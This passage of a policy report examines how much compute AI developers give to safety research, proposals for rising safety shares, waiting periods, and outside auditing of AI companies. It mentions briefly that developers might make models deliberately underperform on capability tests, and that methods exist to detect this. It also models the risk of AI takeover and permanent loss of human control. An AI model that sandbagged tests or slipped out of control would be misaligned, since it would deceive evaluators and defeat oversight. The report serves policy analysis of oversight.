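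Anthropic acknowledged that comparing developers will require a common method and independent checks. An industry-wide comparison would also need figures from Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, calculated by the same rules, including those for mixed projects and classifiers.

### What one week can show

A week is about 2% of a year, and a developer's use of compute can change sharply from one week to the next. Suppose safety researchers use 6 units of compute every week. In a week when the company is also training a large model, R&D might use 100 units in total, so the safety share would be 6%. If the training run ended and its 40 units went to serving customers, R&D would drop to 60 units and the safety share would rise to 10%, even though safety researchers still used 6 units. A training pause like OpenAI's could have the same effect.

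The July figure may also have gone out of date quickly. Anthropic estimated that Claude led less than 1% of its AI R&D work in February and 26% in August, so the company's research was changing fast around the week it measured. Anthropic said it would expect its numbers to change if developers coordinated on a slower pace.

A developer that chooses which week to report after seeing the data can choose a flattering one. A figure as low as 6% gives little reason to suspect that here, but later figures will be more convincing if the company sets the dates in advance.

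The percentage also doesn't show how much compute safety research used. If Anthropic's R&D had used the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips, an invented number, 6% would be 6,000 chips, or about a million GPU-hours in the week. At that rate, safety researchers could use as much compute in 42 weeks as training the invented model in the first section took. If R&D compute doubled and the safety share fell to 4%, safety researchers would still have a third more compute than before.

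The 6% figure is therefore decent evidence that work Anthropic regarded as purely safety research used a small part of its R&D compute that week. It is weak evidence about the rest of the year, and it doesn't show whether the share is rising or falling.

### Whether anyone outside has checked

When Anthropic published the 6% figure, it was still planning to bring in outside evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. By November it had begun working with embedded evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

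METR had already examined other parts of Anthropic's work. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR interviewed employees and analysed internal data that the company provided over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, to investigate how fast development was accelerating. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This estimate does not confirm Anthropic's figure for the share of compute it uses for safety.

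The review also shows that readers may have to take a lot on trust even after outsiders have examined a company from the inside. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it contained information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. If evaluators check the 6% figure under similar terms, the public may learn that they agree with it without seeing the list of projects behind it.

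OpenAI's 20% figure is also self-reported, and a single percentage, unlike a declared training run, gives outsiders nothing to cross-check. The regular audited reports that Lifland proposes would help. For now, laws against false statements give Anthropic some reason to be accurate, particularly because it published its 6% figure in the months before a planned stock-market listing.

### Is 6% too little?

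In the July week, the rest of Anthropic's R&D received almost 16 times as much compute as safety research did. That is a striking ratio for a company whose chief executive says safety work needs time to catch up. A critic could also point to OpenAI's Superalignment team, whose research was hurt by a shortage of compute, according to one of Kahn's sources.

Anthropic answers that safety research often needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so the compute share does not represent the company's whole safety effort. Some evidence from interpretability research supports this. Training a single dictionary of features takes very little compute, and in the exercise where four teams looked for a planted flaw, better access to the model probably helped more than extra chips would have. A small team with a good method may also find more problems than a large team with a poor one, which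 a compute share would not show.

But staff and compute also depend on each other. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers without compute cannot find out which of their ideas work, and that compute is useless without researchers who have something to run. He uses a model of AI software research in which

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

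The same formula gives a rough idea of what a larger share might achieve, though nobody has shown that safety research follows it. If Anthropic doubled safety research from 6% to 12% of R&D compute and kept the same staff, safety progress would be 2^0.45 times as fast, or about 37% faster. The rest of R&D would go from 94% to 88% of the compute and slow down by about 3%. If safety research depends much less on compute, with an exponent of 0.2 instead of 0.45, doubling its compute would still speed it up by about 15%.

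On these numbers, the case for a larger share is fairly strong, because the rest of the company's research would lose little. The case would fail if Anthropic's safety researchers already had all the compute they could use. The best way to find out is to ask how often Anthropic turns down their requests for compute, and why.

The argument that staff matter more than chips also gets weaker as AI does more of the research, because a safety team needs more compute to add an AI researcher. Leike gave this as one reason for the size of OpenAI's 2023 pledge. If Claude goes on to lead most of Anthropic's research, a safety team with 6% of the compute could end up with not much more than 6% of the labour.

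## Proposals for a safety share that rises with capability

Anthropic's 6% is far below the shares that outside researchers have proposed. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other AI researchers argued that safety and ethical use should get at least a third of AI R&D budgets. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a budget includes salaries and "ethical use" covers more than safety research. No frontier developer has publicly adopted the one-third figure, and none of the laws in Europe, California or New York sets a minimum. Gan points out that the White House Accord of September 2026 doesn't set one either.

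The 2026 proposals set shares of compute instead of money, and some would raise the safety share as models become more capable.

### Minimum shares for customers and safety

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released *How to pace the US frontier*, a plan that gives the US government four options: a temporary halt to capability improvements, minimum compute shares for certain uses, a limit on which models companies may use for AI research, and a cap on assessed risk. Under the compute option, a company would use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for capabilities R&D. Because some safety research also improves capabilities, the group assumes that the 25% would advance them as much as another 5% of compute spent on capabilities R&D.

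Serving customers could become a loophole if a company trained new models on the resulting data. The group therefore proposes that companies agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from outside.

The safety minimum would start at about 5%, low enough that little harm would follow if companies used all of it on capabilities. Regulators would raise the minimum towards 25% once this compute was producing safety progress without much capability progress. They would also measure the models' capabilities and adjust the shares if those were advancing too fast.

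The AI Futures Project acknowledges that any constant limit on R&D compute provides most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. It thinks time is more valuable later, when the danger is greater and AI systems can help with safety research. This is the main argument for making the rules stricter as capability rises.

In November two members of the group, Dean and Larsen, proposed replacing the two minimums with a cap on the share of compute used for capabilities R&D. In their example, a company cuts that share from 64% to 19%. The share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%, and the share for R&D with little effect on capabilities rises from 4% to 11%. A company could meet the cap without giving any compute to safety research, so the cap controls the speed of development more directly than the amount of safety work. Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15% cap from January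 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress driven by AI research systems, by about a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to agree on something more durable.

### 25% by 205 points

ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ties the share to a specific level of capability. Developers would commit to using 25% of their compute for safety by the time models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and a larger share after that. One attraction is that this gives companies something definite to accept or reject. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that "no one knows" what slowing AI development would mean in practice.

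Epoch AI's index combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. It estimates each test's difficulty and each model's capability together, so models that took different tests can be compared. Because the scale has no natural zero, the meaningful comparison between two models is the difference in their scores, not the ratio. A model at 205 is 36 points above GPT-6 Astra, which stands at 169, but it is not 21% more capable.

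To turn that gap into danger, ptd starts from METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. A rise of 5 points on the index used to go with a doubling of the time horizon, and ptd assumes that it also means a doubling of danger:

increase in danger = 2^((205 − 169) ÷ 5) = 2^7.2 ≈ 147

ptd puts the damage from the 2026 hack of Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, at $3 billion to $6 billion, and calls it arguably the most damaging AI attack so far. Multiplying by 147 gives $440 billion to $880 billion. The Chernobyl nuclear disaster, by ptd's figure, cost $700 billion. On these assumptions, 205 is roughly the score at which an AI attack could do as much damage as Chernobyl.

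ptd admits that the doubling rule is heavily simplified and inaccurate, and the result is very sensitive to it. Starting from $4.5 billion, the middle of the Binance range, attacks would reach Chernobyl's cost at about 191 points if danger doubled every 3 points, and at about 242 if it doubled every 10.

The 25% also comes from nuclear power. ptd writes that safety often makes up at least 20% to 30% of a plant's capital cost, and chooses the midpoint. The comparison shows that an industry can bear a safety cost of that size, but it is a poor guide to how much compute AI safety research needs. A nuclear plant's safety budget pays for equipment that engineers already know how to build, such as containment structures and backup cooling. The closest equivalents at an AI company are misuse classifiers, monitors and security, not research into unsolved problems. OpenAI's 20% monitoring overhead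 is therefore a better match for the nuclear figure than Anthropic's 6%.

The nuclear share also results from safety standards rather than a spending target. Regulators decide how safe a plant must be, engineers design it to that standard, and the cost follows. AI has no comparable standard, so a share can't be worked out the same way.

As with Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures, the percentage depends on which total it is measured against. If R&D takes 60% of a company's compute, 25% of all compute is about 42% of R&D compute.

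### Whether 205 would come too late

ptd does not think 25% at 205 points would be enough. The AI Futures Project's model puts AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks at about 210 points, which is only one doubling later by ptd's rule. ptd's case is political: companies might actually accept this commitment, and it would set a precedent for stricter ones.

The last 5 points, from 205 to 210, could pass quickly. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's progress on the index since October 2025 has been about twice as fast as before. If the best models gained 15 points a year, an illustrative rate, they would go from 169 to 205 in 29 months and reach 210 four months later. At 30 points a year, they would reach 205 in 14 months and 210 in two more. A company that waited until 205 to start moving chips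 and hiring researchers would have very little time to use them before 210.

The score may also become harder to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure. A company would also have a reason to keep its score down. The AI Futures Project warns that developers might make models deliberately underperform on tests, though it thinks evaluators could probably detect this by training the models further on the tested tasks and having AI auditors review the company's research.

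The temptation is greatest if the whole duty takes effect at a single score, so that a company must commit a quarter of its compute at 205 points but nothing at 204. Raising the share steadily from 6% at 169 points to 25% at 205 would add about half a percentage point for each point on the index. An error of 3 points would then change the share by only 1.6 percentage points, and safety teams would have time to grow.

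### Gan's model of who should pay

Extra safety compute has to come from either customers or capability research. Gan, an economist, compared the two options in a model of the 18 months between AI that can fully automate coding and AI that outperforms top experts. At the start, a hypothetical developer uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. A regulator tries to minimise the chance of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI, while limiting how much service customers lose and how long each new capability is delayed.

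The danger in any month is

hazard = (risk from running models this capable + risk from making them more capable) × e^(−safety knowledge)

Safety research adds to knowledge every month, and knowledge reduces all later danger by the same proportion. Slowing capability research gives knowledge more time to build up before each advance, but it also means running dangerous models for longer. In Gan's baseline the first effect is larger, so a unit of safety compute taken from capability research reduces danger 25% more than a unit taken from customers.

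Taking the extra safety compute from capability research can nevertheless leave customers worse off, because it delays both better models and the date when capability research ends and frees its chips for other uses. If customers could use all those chips immediately, the delay would hurt them enough that the extra safety compute should come from their share. If they could not use more than their original 45%, capability research should give up some compute as well. The break-even point is a customer share of 63.5% after the 18 months.

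That answer changes when a developer already puts most of its compute into research, because losing one percentage point then slows it less. Above a research share of 64%, the compute for safety should come from capability research, no matter how much compute customers could use. Gan cites Anthropic's stock-market filing, which shows that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That would favor capability research as the source, but the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the true research share could be below 64%.

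When the regulator asks for more safety compute, taking it from capability research also becomes better than taking it from customers, because each further cut hurts customers more than the last.

### From 75% to 51%

In the main scenario, customers can lose 11.5% of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. This allows the developer to hold a constant safety share of 14.8% instead of 5%, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. The probability falls to 51% if the developer instead starts with more than a third of its compute in safety research and reduces the share to 5% by the halfway point in capability. If the starting probability is 25%, the same approach reduces it to 14%.

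Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and describes the results as a conditional scenario, not as estimates. The size of the reduction also depends heavily on how productive safety research is assumed to be. Gan based this assumption on the same example, in which a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Under this assumption, a year of safety research at a 5% share removes about 64% of all later danger. If safety research is less productive, the benefit would be smaller.

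Gan also assumes that half of the original rate of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and that the other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so doubling the share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. The model also has compute doubling every six months whatever the developer does, and the danger ending once AI outperforms top experts, perhaps because AI still under control can help keep its successors safe. When Gan instead let the danger continue, a constant safety share with the same cost to customers left the probability of catastrophe at 99%.

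The table compares how each plan divides a company's compute. In Dean and Larsen's example, the remaining compute goes to misuse classifiers or sits idle. Gan's early increase simplifies the best schedule, which switches once, 30% of the way through the capability range, and leaves a 52% probability of catastrophe.

| Plan | Customers | Capabilities R&D | Safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, full minimums | 70% | 5% | 25% |
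| Dean and Larsen, example after the cut | 51% | 19% | 11% |
| Gan, starting point | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| Gan, constant increase | 35% | 50% | 15% |
| Gan, early increase | 24%, then 45% | 50% | 26%, then 5% |

A company that uses about 25% of its compute for safety could use 5% or 50% for capabilities R&D. If it promises only the safety share, it has said little about how fast it will develop more capable models.

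### A share that rises or falls

Gan's best schedule for the safety share starts high and falls, the opposite of what ptd proposes, because knowledge gained early protects against everything that comes later and customers lose less by giving up compute while models are weaker. Gan calculates that for the safety share to rise relative to the customer share, the productivity of safety research would need to grow at least 3.2-fold as models advance, and even this might not be enough.

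The AI Futures Project expects advanced AI to help a great deal with safety research, so it might well predict such growth, but no one has measured it. Gan also assumes that a given share of compute produces the same amount of safety knowledge however many chips the company has. If the same share produced more knowledge in a larger fleet, the case for starting with a high share would be weaker.

The two schedules can be combined, because Gan's model starts only when AI can fully automate coding. A developer could raise its safety share from today's level to about a third by then, and reduce it later if safety research had made enough progress. On this view, reaching 25% at 205 points is too late, because 205 points is close to the end of the period Gan studies.

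### Waiting periods and training delays

Anthropic has instead set a waiting period. In November 2026 it promised not to use any new model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" for capabilities research for 14 days after training it. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the full commitment, which Anthropic calls an experiment. The company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, while continuing its other research. Amodei wants a law to require a longer wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

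In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to forecast the effects. The table also includes Dean and Larsen's estimate for a compute cap.

| Measure | Forecast delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, if kept up as AI takes over research | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research, 4 weeks before it can do nearly all white-collar work |
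| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months before the same two points |
| 15% cap on capabilities R&D from January 2027 | About a year before the intelligence explosion |

All four forecasts are highly uncertain and come from one group, which favours compute caps. Lifland thinks 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. But the small effect of the training delay still makes sense, because the delay affects only one run and researchers can keep improving their methods during the six weeks. The run will probably produce a better model when it starts.

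Häggström, who thinks companies should stop altogether, calls the 14-day wait wholly inadequate. He calculates that it would add at most 84 days, or 14 days for each of six more generations of Anthropic's model, Claude. That total assumes no progress during each wait, but researchers can keep working with the previous model, which probably explains why Lifland's forecast is closer to four weeks.

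The advantage of a fixed wait over a fixed share is that it slows development more as development speeds up. A 14-day wait takes up 8% of the gap between models if a company produces one every six months, but almost half if it produces one every month. The restriction therefore tightens without anyone measuring capability on an index. But a wait gives safety researchers no extra chips, so the AI Futures Project suggests that a government could combine it with a minimum safety share.

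A wait is also harder to check than it looks. Anthropic has to decide which models advance the frontier, whereas Lifland's forecast for the longer wait assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. Lifland argues that an outsider would still need reliable compute reports, because a company could run the new model on unmonitored chips to do research.

### Shortages of ideas and people

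Safety research may need good ideas and skilled people more than chips. In 2023 Leike said none of the existing alignment methods was ready to run at scale. A company that had to use 25% of its compute for safety might fill the quota with large experiments and learn little from them.

Gan's model suggests that a shortage of ideas is a reason to slow capability research, even if it weakens the case for more safety compute. If nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, extra chips add little, but slower capability research still gives researchers more time to think. In that case, any extra safety compute should come from capability research, even if customers could use all the chips that capability research would eventually free.

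Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were too weak to show the behaviour that safety researchers most needed to understand. By contrast, he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic's own measures are likely to provide far less time than that.

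Some people with good safety ideas may not work at AI companies. The AI Futures Project proposes letting companies meet the safety minimum by donating compute to outside nonprofits, which would help researchers who have experiments to run but no chips.

### The temptation to relabel

A required safety share gives companies a reason to describe capability research as safety research. Even honest companies will find many projects hard to classify. To counter this, the AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish the results and most of the code from research done with the safety share. A company that used the share for capability research would then fund the work alone while its competitors also benefited.

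Requiring researchers to publish their code would discourage the worst abuses, but they might then avoid testing their ideas on the company's most advanced systems. Some findings, such as new ways around a model's safeguards, could also be dangerous to release. The plan allows exceptions, such as for code that would reveal a model's design, and auditors would have to decide whether each request was genuine.

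Mixed projects also matter in Gan's model. In the ten versions where safety work does not advance capability, a constant share that the regulator chose in advance did almost as well as one chosen with full knowledge: the probability of catastrophe differed by at most 0.15 percentage points. When safety work might also advance capability, the gap grew to as much as 5.9 points in the case where customers can use all the freed chips. A regulator would therefore gain more from learning how much safety work advances capability than from learning exactly how productive that work is.

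### Rivals that do not follow

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, says that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. How far this pressure applies to a safety share depends on where the chips come from. If they would otherwise serve customers, the company keeps its technical lead but loses revenue that could have paid for more chips. Gan's model leaves out this effect.

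Taking chips from capability research puts a company behind its competitors unless they do the same. Häggström thinks a company on course to cause a catastrophe should slow down anyway. Amodei has committed Anthropic to taking some steps alone, but he argues that broader limits need coordination between companies, and that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. The AI Futures Project would avoid the problem within the United States by applying the same rules to every frontier company.

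China would remain outside those rules. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States could slow down without losing its advantage over China, because that advantage comes mainly from having about nine times as much AI compute rather than from a research lead of a few months. The AI Futures Project adds that slower American progress would also slow China, since Chinese companies would have less advanced models and methods to copy or steal. Lifland, however, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China.

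## Outside auditors and embedded evaluators

A company that moves chips to safety research wants to know whether its competitors are doing the same, and so does the public. Outsiders mostly have only what the companies choose to publish, and two studies from 2025 show how little they can establish from this.

### What public documents can show

Sixteen companies signed the voluntary commitments that the White House first announced in July 2023. Apple was the last to join, in July 2024, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024). *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores all sixteen against a rubric, using public information about what each company had done. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, Apple scored lowest at 13%, and the average was about 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60%.

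A low score could mean that a company did little or that it published little, and the study's evidence does not always show which. Two years after the first companies signed, it was still highly uncertain what they had done to fulfill their commitments. The study attributes this partly to the commitments' vague wording and partly to a flaw in their design, because nobody created a way to monitor the companies or inform the public.

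OpenAI had the best score in the study, yet outsiders still could not check its 20% pledge, which was not one of the White House commitments. With this method, researchers can credit a company for a policy document they can find, but they cannot verify GPU-hours the company has never disclosed.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, which they based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises its decisions about them. For each company and criterion, they published a score, the relevant quotes and their reasoning, so that others could check their judgement.

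Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would reach 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, the category that includes auditing, where such a company would score 75% and the median was 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk.

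Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that a company may do more or less than its framework says. Anthropic's 34% score also predates the February 2026 rewrite of its framework. Still, the study is good evidence that outsiders mostly could not hold a company to its words. The frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development. The old compute triggers were more definite, but checking them still required figures that only the companies had.

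### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose giving outside auditors access to information about developers' compute allocation, training processes, governance records and model internals, as well as interviews with staff. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party checks of developers' safety and security claims, and of their systems and practices, based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". They want auditors to examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, because tests of one model can miss risks that come from how the company works.

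Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, which corresponds to the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and takes a broader view of risks across the company. At AAL-3, the auditor would take still less for granted. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

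Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. The table roughly matches the levels to the compute promises in the first section.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Compute promise it could support |
|---|---|---|
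| AAL-1 | Mostly the company's own information about one system | A trigger, if the company declares its training runs honestly |
| AAL-2 | More internal records from across the company | A safety share, if the company shows records for all its chips |
| AAL-3 | Few assumptions about the company's honesty | A safety share or a limit, with better evidence that no chips are missing |
| AAL-4 | Evidence that rules out material deception | A limit, even if the company is trying to cheat |

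A trigger concerns only a few training runs. If a company says its new model took 3.5 times as much compute as the last one it tested, an AAL-1 auditor could compare that claim with the records of both runs. A share pledge covers everything the company runs, so it needs at least AAL-2. AAL-2 should be enough to catch a company that classifies projects too generously or, as one of Kahn's sources said of OpenAI, never settles how to calculate its percentage, but it may not catch one that hides a data centre. A limit needs AAL-3 or AAL-4, which don't exist yet.

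Some of the paper's contributors work at organisations that evaluate AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, which would probably benefit from more demand for audits. Its claims about how quickly auditing could grow therefore call for some caution. But the paper also says that half of its levels are out of reach, which somewhat weakens the concern that it is promoting its contributors' services.

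Brundage and colleagues also warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions change. For Anthropic's 6% safety share, an auditor might limit the finding to the measured week, or to the period before the company starts its next large training run. To keep findings current, Brundage and colleagues would combine occasional deep assessments with reviews after major events and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. Compute use would suit automated monitoring because computers already log it.

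### What financial auditing teaches

A listed company pays the firm that audits its accounts, which gives the firm a reason to keep its client happy. In 2000, the year before it collapsed, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more for consulting and other services than for the audit. In 2002 the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred auditors from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit. The act left companies paying their own auditors, but it made independent members of the board responsible for hiring them and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms.

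Brundage and colleagues propose similar rules for AI auditors. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. People moving between auditing and the industry would have to wait before taking certain roles. A nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

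They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. One option would be for a regulator to collect the money from developers and assign the auditors itself. This would remove the auditor's main reason to please the company, although the regulator would need enough expertise to choose well. New York will already charge large developers for the cost of administering its law, so adding a charge for audits would be a modest change.

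A compute audit would need an agreed definition of safety compute as well as an independent auditor. Financial auditors work with detailed accounting rules that define what counts as revenue and when a company may record it, but no such rules exist for safety compute. The invented company in Dean and Larsen's example could honestly report a safety share of 4%, 6% or 8%. Without an agreed definition, even a completely independent auditor could approve any of the three, and a company that chose both the auditor and the definition would face little risk of an unfavorable result.

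### External review at Anthropic

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic sends a private version of a Risk Report to one or more outside organisations for review, and they then publish their comments. The company calls this an experiment because there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for such reviews.

Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but it must consult its board and get approval from its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Reviewers need experience in testing for dangerous abilities and must understand how such tests can mislead. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their superiors must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also must not have a close personal relationship with anyone at the company. Anthropic also says that a reviewer's income, reputation and success should not depend entirely on Anthropic and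 similar companies, which still allows a firm that gets most of its income from AI developers.

Anthropic may remove material from the reviewers' copy of the report only to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, although it can divide the report among several reviewers with different expertise. Reviewers receive the report within a week after the board and the Trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Even if both deadlines are met, a review could appear as late as 37 days after the board receives the report. By then, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would already have approved the report. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board considers the report.

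Reviewers can publish criticism of the report and of Anthropic's conduct during the review. They also assess whether the cuts in the public version are reasonable and whether any of the missing material matters to their disagreements with the company. But they may not reveal confidential information, and Anthropic's examples include a model's "architecture, cost, or size". Estimating training compute requires that kind of information. A reviewer who knew the number of parameters could work out how much compute a model took and tell the public whether Anthropic's account was sound, but could not give readers the number to repeat the calculation.

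Anthropic must obtain full external review of a report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust decides whether a report is that heavily redacted. The 200 or more employees who see the full report could object to the decision. The Trust can also request a review in other cases, but that review may be private.

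METR has done several reviews of this kind. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) is based on an unredacted report about Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic shared on 3 March. METR judged that the report generally presented its evidence clearly, but that more analysis would improve some parts. In May, METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report on risks from automated research and development. The *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that for the earlier version, METR saw five passages missing from the public report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. METR tries to mark every conclusion that draws on non-public evidence, so readers can see where they have to trust METR.

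Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The report was a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside the companies that develop them. METR wrote that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

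By contrast, Anthropic withheld much of the evidence behind METR's October study from the public, because the study covered how the company makes progress. An audit of compute would be more like the October study than the pilot, so the public could see very little of the evidence even if the audit's conclusion was sound.

These reviews concerned risks and the pace of research, not how the companies divide their compute. A compute promise might fit better with the check that Anthropic commissions from a third party about once a year, which covers whether the company followed its policy's main procedural commitments. If Anthropic added a promise to give safety research 10% of its R&D compute each quarter, this annual check would be a natural place to verify it. At present, the policy only requires the Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee "the allocation of sufficient resources" to carrying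 out the policy, and a reviewer could confirm that the officer has this duty without learning how many chips anyone received.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's, as some have done at Anthropic since autumn 2026. An external reviewer mostly reads what the company has written and asks questions about it, so an embedded evaluator has a better chance of noticing what the company left out. A reviewer reading an annual report would probably never learn that leaders had refused a safety team's requests for chips, as Kahn's sources said happened at OpenAI, but an embedded evaluator working alongside the team could learn of it within weeks. Embedded evaluators could also ask researchers what a project was for, which is often the only way to decide whether it counts as safety research. At Anthropic,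 they could find out whether safety researchers already have all the compute they can use, which the 6% figure does not measure.

Evaluators who work this closely with a company may come to like its staff and share their assumptions. To reduce this risk, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long the inspectors it keeps at commercial nuclear power plants can stay at one site. An AI company could rotate its evaluators too, but each newcomer would need time to learn how the company labels its projects and assigns its chips.

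Evaluators invited by a company also depend on it for continued access. Even a nonprofit that takes no money from the company can't do its work without that access. The government evaluators proposed in the draft SAFE AI Act would largely avoid this problem, because a company could not remove them for writing an unfavorable report. Until such a law exists, the most useful protection would be a written right to say publicly that the company has reduced or ended the evaluator's access, so that an evaluator's sudden departure would itself be informative.

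Embedded evaluators see so much confidential material that the company will want broad limits on what they publish. But they would not need to publish much about a compute commitment. It would help a great deal if they could state whether the company's figure was correct, whether they had seen all the records they requested, and whether they would have classified any large project differently.

A dispute might also call for a separate inquiry. In July 2026 METR described how outside researchers could investigate cases in which AI agents had acted against people's intentions. It set out the questions they should answer, the access they might need and how they should share their findings. A similar procedure would have been useful in 2024, when OpenAI and its former staff disagreed about facts relating to its 20% pledge. The company's internal records could have helped to settle the disagreement.

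### The White House Accord

METR could not audit the whole industry alone, and six companies now need auditors. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

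According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company that signed the accord promises internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The controls must also keep models from hacking into systems. An internal team must make sure the controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator must also assess them. An independent board committee receives reports from both and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

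Neither account mentions compute or spending on safety. This fits Gan's observation that the accord sets no minimum share for safety. An auditor could find that every control worked as intended at a company that gave safety research 1% of its compute.

The accord had no dates at first. In December the companies agreed to a timetable, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

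| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor and publish a dated plan for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring minimum standards for the controls into effect and try to convene the independent board committee to check compliance |

The companies must hire their auditors a month before they must have standards for the auditors to apply. This could work well if the auditors point out gaps in the drafts, but an auditor that helps write the standards will later judge its own work. The commitments remain voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

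The accord also leaves open who can be an auditor. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) argues that without rules on qualifications, independence and conflicts of interest, two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. A company might hire the firm that designed its controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that it excludes the main risks, and customers could mistake a favourable report for approval of the whole system. Desai's firm sells AI assurance, so it would gain from rules that favour accredited assessors. The criticism is still right, and the Enron scandal showed the same danger of auditors having conflicts of interest.

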